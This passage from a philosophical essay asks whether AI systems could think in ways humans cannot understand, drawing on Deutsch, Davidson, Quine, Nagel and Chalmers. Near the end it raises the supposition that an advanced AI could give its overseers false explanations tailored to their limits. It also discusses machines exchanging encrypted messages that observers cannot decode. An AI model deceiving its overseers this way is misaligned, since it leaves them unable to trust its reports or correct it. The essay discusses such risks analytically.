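Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for a state that researchers can find reliably and that changes the model's behaviour when they alter it, but that no human label fits well. Researchers could then study it by number or location without knowing what it means. This is the closest anyone has come to a test for cognitive closure in a language model, but it could never be conclusive, since a label that fits may exist without anyone having found it. Pierucci and colleagues also point out that many interpretability tools start from human ideas, so it isn't surprising that these tools mostly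 find human ideas.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, denies that any intelligence could be beyond human understanding in principle. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. He regards the human brain as such a computer, so he concludes that people can think anything an artificial general intelligence can. The only differences would be in speed and memory, which he thinks technology can remove. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that every thinker, human or artificial, creates knowledge by guessing and then criticising the guesses.

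*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces an earlier argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper always have. He called the idea of a limit that no such help could overcome "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

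McGinn had already explained why something that one kind of mind can't understand need not be supernatural. It can still have an ordinary natural explanation that another kind of mind could grasp. Monkeys can't conceive of electrons, for example, but electrons are still natural. Deutsch therefore needs to show that people have crossed a threshold that monkeys have not. He thinks they have, and that the abilities that make someone a general explainer arrived together in "one jump to universality", though he says he assumes this only tentatively.

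Being a universal computer is not enough for understanding, because universal computers may be very common. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram argues that swirling patterns on a lifeless planet may be as computationally sophisticated as anything on Earth, and he is willing to call them an alien intelligence. Anyone who rejects that label must conclude that understanding requires more than universal computation.

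It is also unclear whether every person is a universal explainer. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast told Deutsch that more than a fifth of Americans in a national survey could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether such people could explain quantum computing. A defender of Deutsch could blame poor schooling or lack of interest instead of a limit of the brain. That may be right, but if every failure can be explained this way, people's failures can't count as evidence against the theory.

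### A language model on paper

Deutsch is clearly right that people can carry out the same computations as a machine. A language model runs on additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations, all of which a patient person could do by hand. Suppose that one token takes a trillion operations and the person does one per second. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the token would take

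1,000,000,000,000 / 31,600,000 ≈ 31,700 years

An answer of 500 tokens would take almost 16 million years. The person would also need to store the weights. A model that needs a trillion operations per token has roughly 500 billion weights, which would fill a billion pages at 500 to a page.

If 8 billion people shared the work equally, each would have only 125 operations to do. They could not all work at once, because some operations depend on the results of others. If the longest chain had 5,160 operations, as in the 60-layer model described earlier, the token would take at least 86 minutes, and with perfect organisation they could produce it in about an hour and a half.

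Nobody taking part would understand the answer any better, like the clerks who solve an equation that none of them has seen. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Some of Searle's critics reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the person inside still doesn't, and a person working through a billion pages of weights with a pencil wouldn't understand the answer either.

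Deutsch doesn't have to claim that simulating a model is the same as understanding it. People who can run a computation can also stop it, change a number and see what happens, so they can test their guesses about it. They may still not find an explanation much shorter than the computation itself. Computers have worked out perfect play in chess endings with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. The computers found these wins by working backwards from every checkmate, a method people understand. But if someone asks why only one move wins in a particular position, the best answer may be that all the others fail.

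Short explanations often exist, because people can ignore most of the details, as they can ignore the individual molecules in a canister of gas. Deutsch can reasonably expect short explanations for much of what a machine does, but universal computation doesn't guarantee one for every question a person might ask.

### A language that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) raised a different objection to the idea of a wholly alien mind. He assumed that having a system of concepts goes with having a language. If none of a creature's concepts had counterparts in ours, people could not translate its language at all, and Davidson asked what reason they would then have to call it a language.

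A listener who treats sounds as speech has to credit the speaker with many detailed beliefs and intentions. But it is hard to know that someone believes, say, that perseverance keeps honour bright without being able to translate some of what he says. So evidence that the sounds are speech is also evidence of what they mean.

Davidson questioned whether an interpreter could help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too strange to put into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

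Another suggestion is that a language could be alien if most of its sentences were true but none could be translated. Davidson answered that people cannot understand truth in a language independently of translation. For example, to say when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, an English speaker has to translate it and say that it is true if and only if snow is white.

Davidson allowed for partial failures of translation. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", which is a different kind of boat. He probably saw the boat correctly but uses the word differently from you. You can work this out because you assume most of his beliefs are right. Davidson called this assumption charity, and thought nobody could begin to interpret a speaker without it. We can make sense of a few untranslatable words when we can translate most of a language,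 but not of a language made up entirely of such words. Davidson also thought that if we can't make sense of systems of concepts being different, we can't make sense of their being the same, so he did not conclude that all speakers share one system.

### Words we know and arguments we can't follow

The philosopher Thomas Nagel accused Davidson of making reality depend on what people can conceive. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagined people whose mental age never rises above nine. If one of them argued that nothing lay beyond their concepts, we would know this was wrong, and other beings might know we were wrong if we argued the same.

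Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, argues that Nagel did not refute the view he was attacking, and that Davidson need not hold it. In *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward illustrates this with a child who has learned chess and can follow a proof that White can force checkmate in two moves, but not a proof of checkmate in four. If Black has 30 possible replies each time, the shorter proof must cover 30 lines of play and the longer one 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, though it uses only words the child knows. Similarly, every truth might be expressible in our language, as Davidson thought, even if some are too complicated for us to grasp.

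The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 is already close to Edward's example, because specialists can check any line of it but do not yet understand why the theorem is true. Davidson's argument may rule out a wholly untranslatable language, but it does not rule out translatable arguments that nobody can follow.

### Rival translations

Davidson built on the work of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who is sometimes taken to have shown that translation is impossible. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "part of a living rabbit" would fit too, since one is present whenever the other is. The linguist could point twice and ask whether it is the same gavagai, but the answer would depend on how she had translated "same". Quine concluded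 that two complete translations of a language could conflict even though both fit everything its speakers say and do, and that there would be no fact about which was right.

Quine's problem is that more than one translation works. Linguists using different translations could trade and hunt with the speakers equally well. Temperature is a harmless example of this, since 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are both correct descriptions of the same temperature.

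Some differences between rival descriptions of a language model matter. For example, an internal state might represent a test or only odd wording, but researchers can distinguish the two by trying oddly worded requests from real users. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that Davidson's interpreter had only a speaker's behaviour as evidence. The philosopher David Lewis allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about the speaker. Nobody knows that much about a person, but Chalmers points out that researchers have nearly complete knowledge of what an AI system computes. This extra evidence may still leave more than one translation, but if those translations agreed about everything the system would do, an engineer could use any of them.

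### Can the brass head speak if nobody could interpret it?

Dyson warned that when the brass head speaks, we may not be able to understand its language. If he meant that nobody could ever interpret any of it, Davidson's argument suggests we would have no reason to say that the head was speaking rather than just making noise.

The head might still be intelligent. *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, and people can recognise that ability without conversation. A head that designed excellent bridges would be intelligent even if its hum meant nothing.

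Observers could also discover that two heads were communicating before they understood the code. Suppose one head sees a playing card and makes a sound, and a second head in another room always picks out the card the first head saw. The observers could tell from this that the sounds carry information. They could also record which sound went with which card, and if each card had its own sound, they would have a complete dictionary after seeing all 52. Here, as Davidson would expect, the evidence that the heads are communicating is also the beginning of a translation.

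Encryption makes decoding the sounds much harder. If the heads combined every message with a fresh secret random key as long as the message, nobody could decode the sounds from recordings alone, however long they tried. Observers would still know from the cards that the heads were communicating. The message itself would still be within human understanding, and anyone who opened the heads and found the key could read it.

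### Partial and costly understanding

Dyson's warning is much stronger if he meant that people will understand only some of what a machine says. Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places, and McGinn's argument requires only one idea that our minds can't grasp. Chalmers suggests that people may need new notation for thoughts that our languages can't express, and that this notation may capture them imperfectly. The evidence that machines and people share many concepts makes partial failure more likely than total failure.

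How much a partial failure of understanding matters depends on what people need to do. McGinn observes that someone blind from birth can't grasp what it is like to see red. But this person can still measure the wavelength of light and predict which objects other people will call red. An engineer who understood a machine's concept in this way might have no practical need to understand it better.

A more ordinary obstacle is time, and it may affect far more decisions. People may be unable to keep up with a fast machine even if they could understand any one of its decisions. Deutsch would expect technology to help, and other machines could certainly produce explanations much faster. But Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could produce false explanations suited to the listener's limits. People would then need a way to check explanations in less time than it would take to work out the decisions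 themselves.
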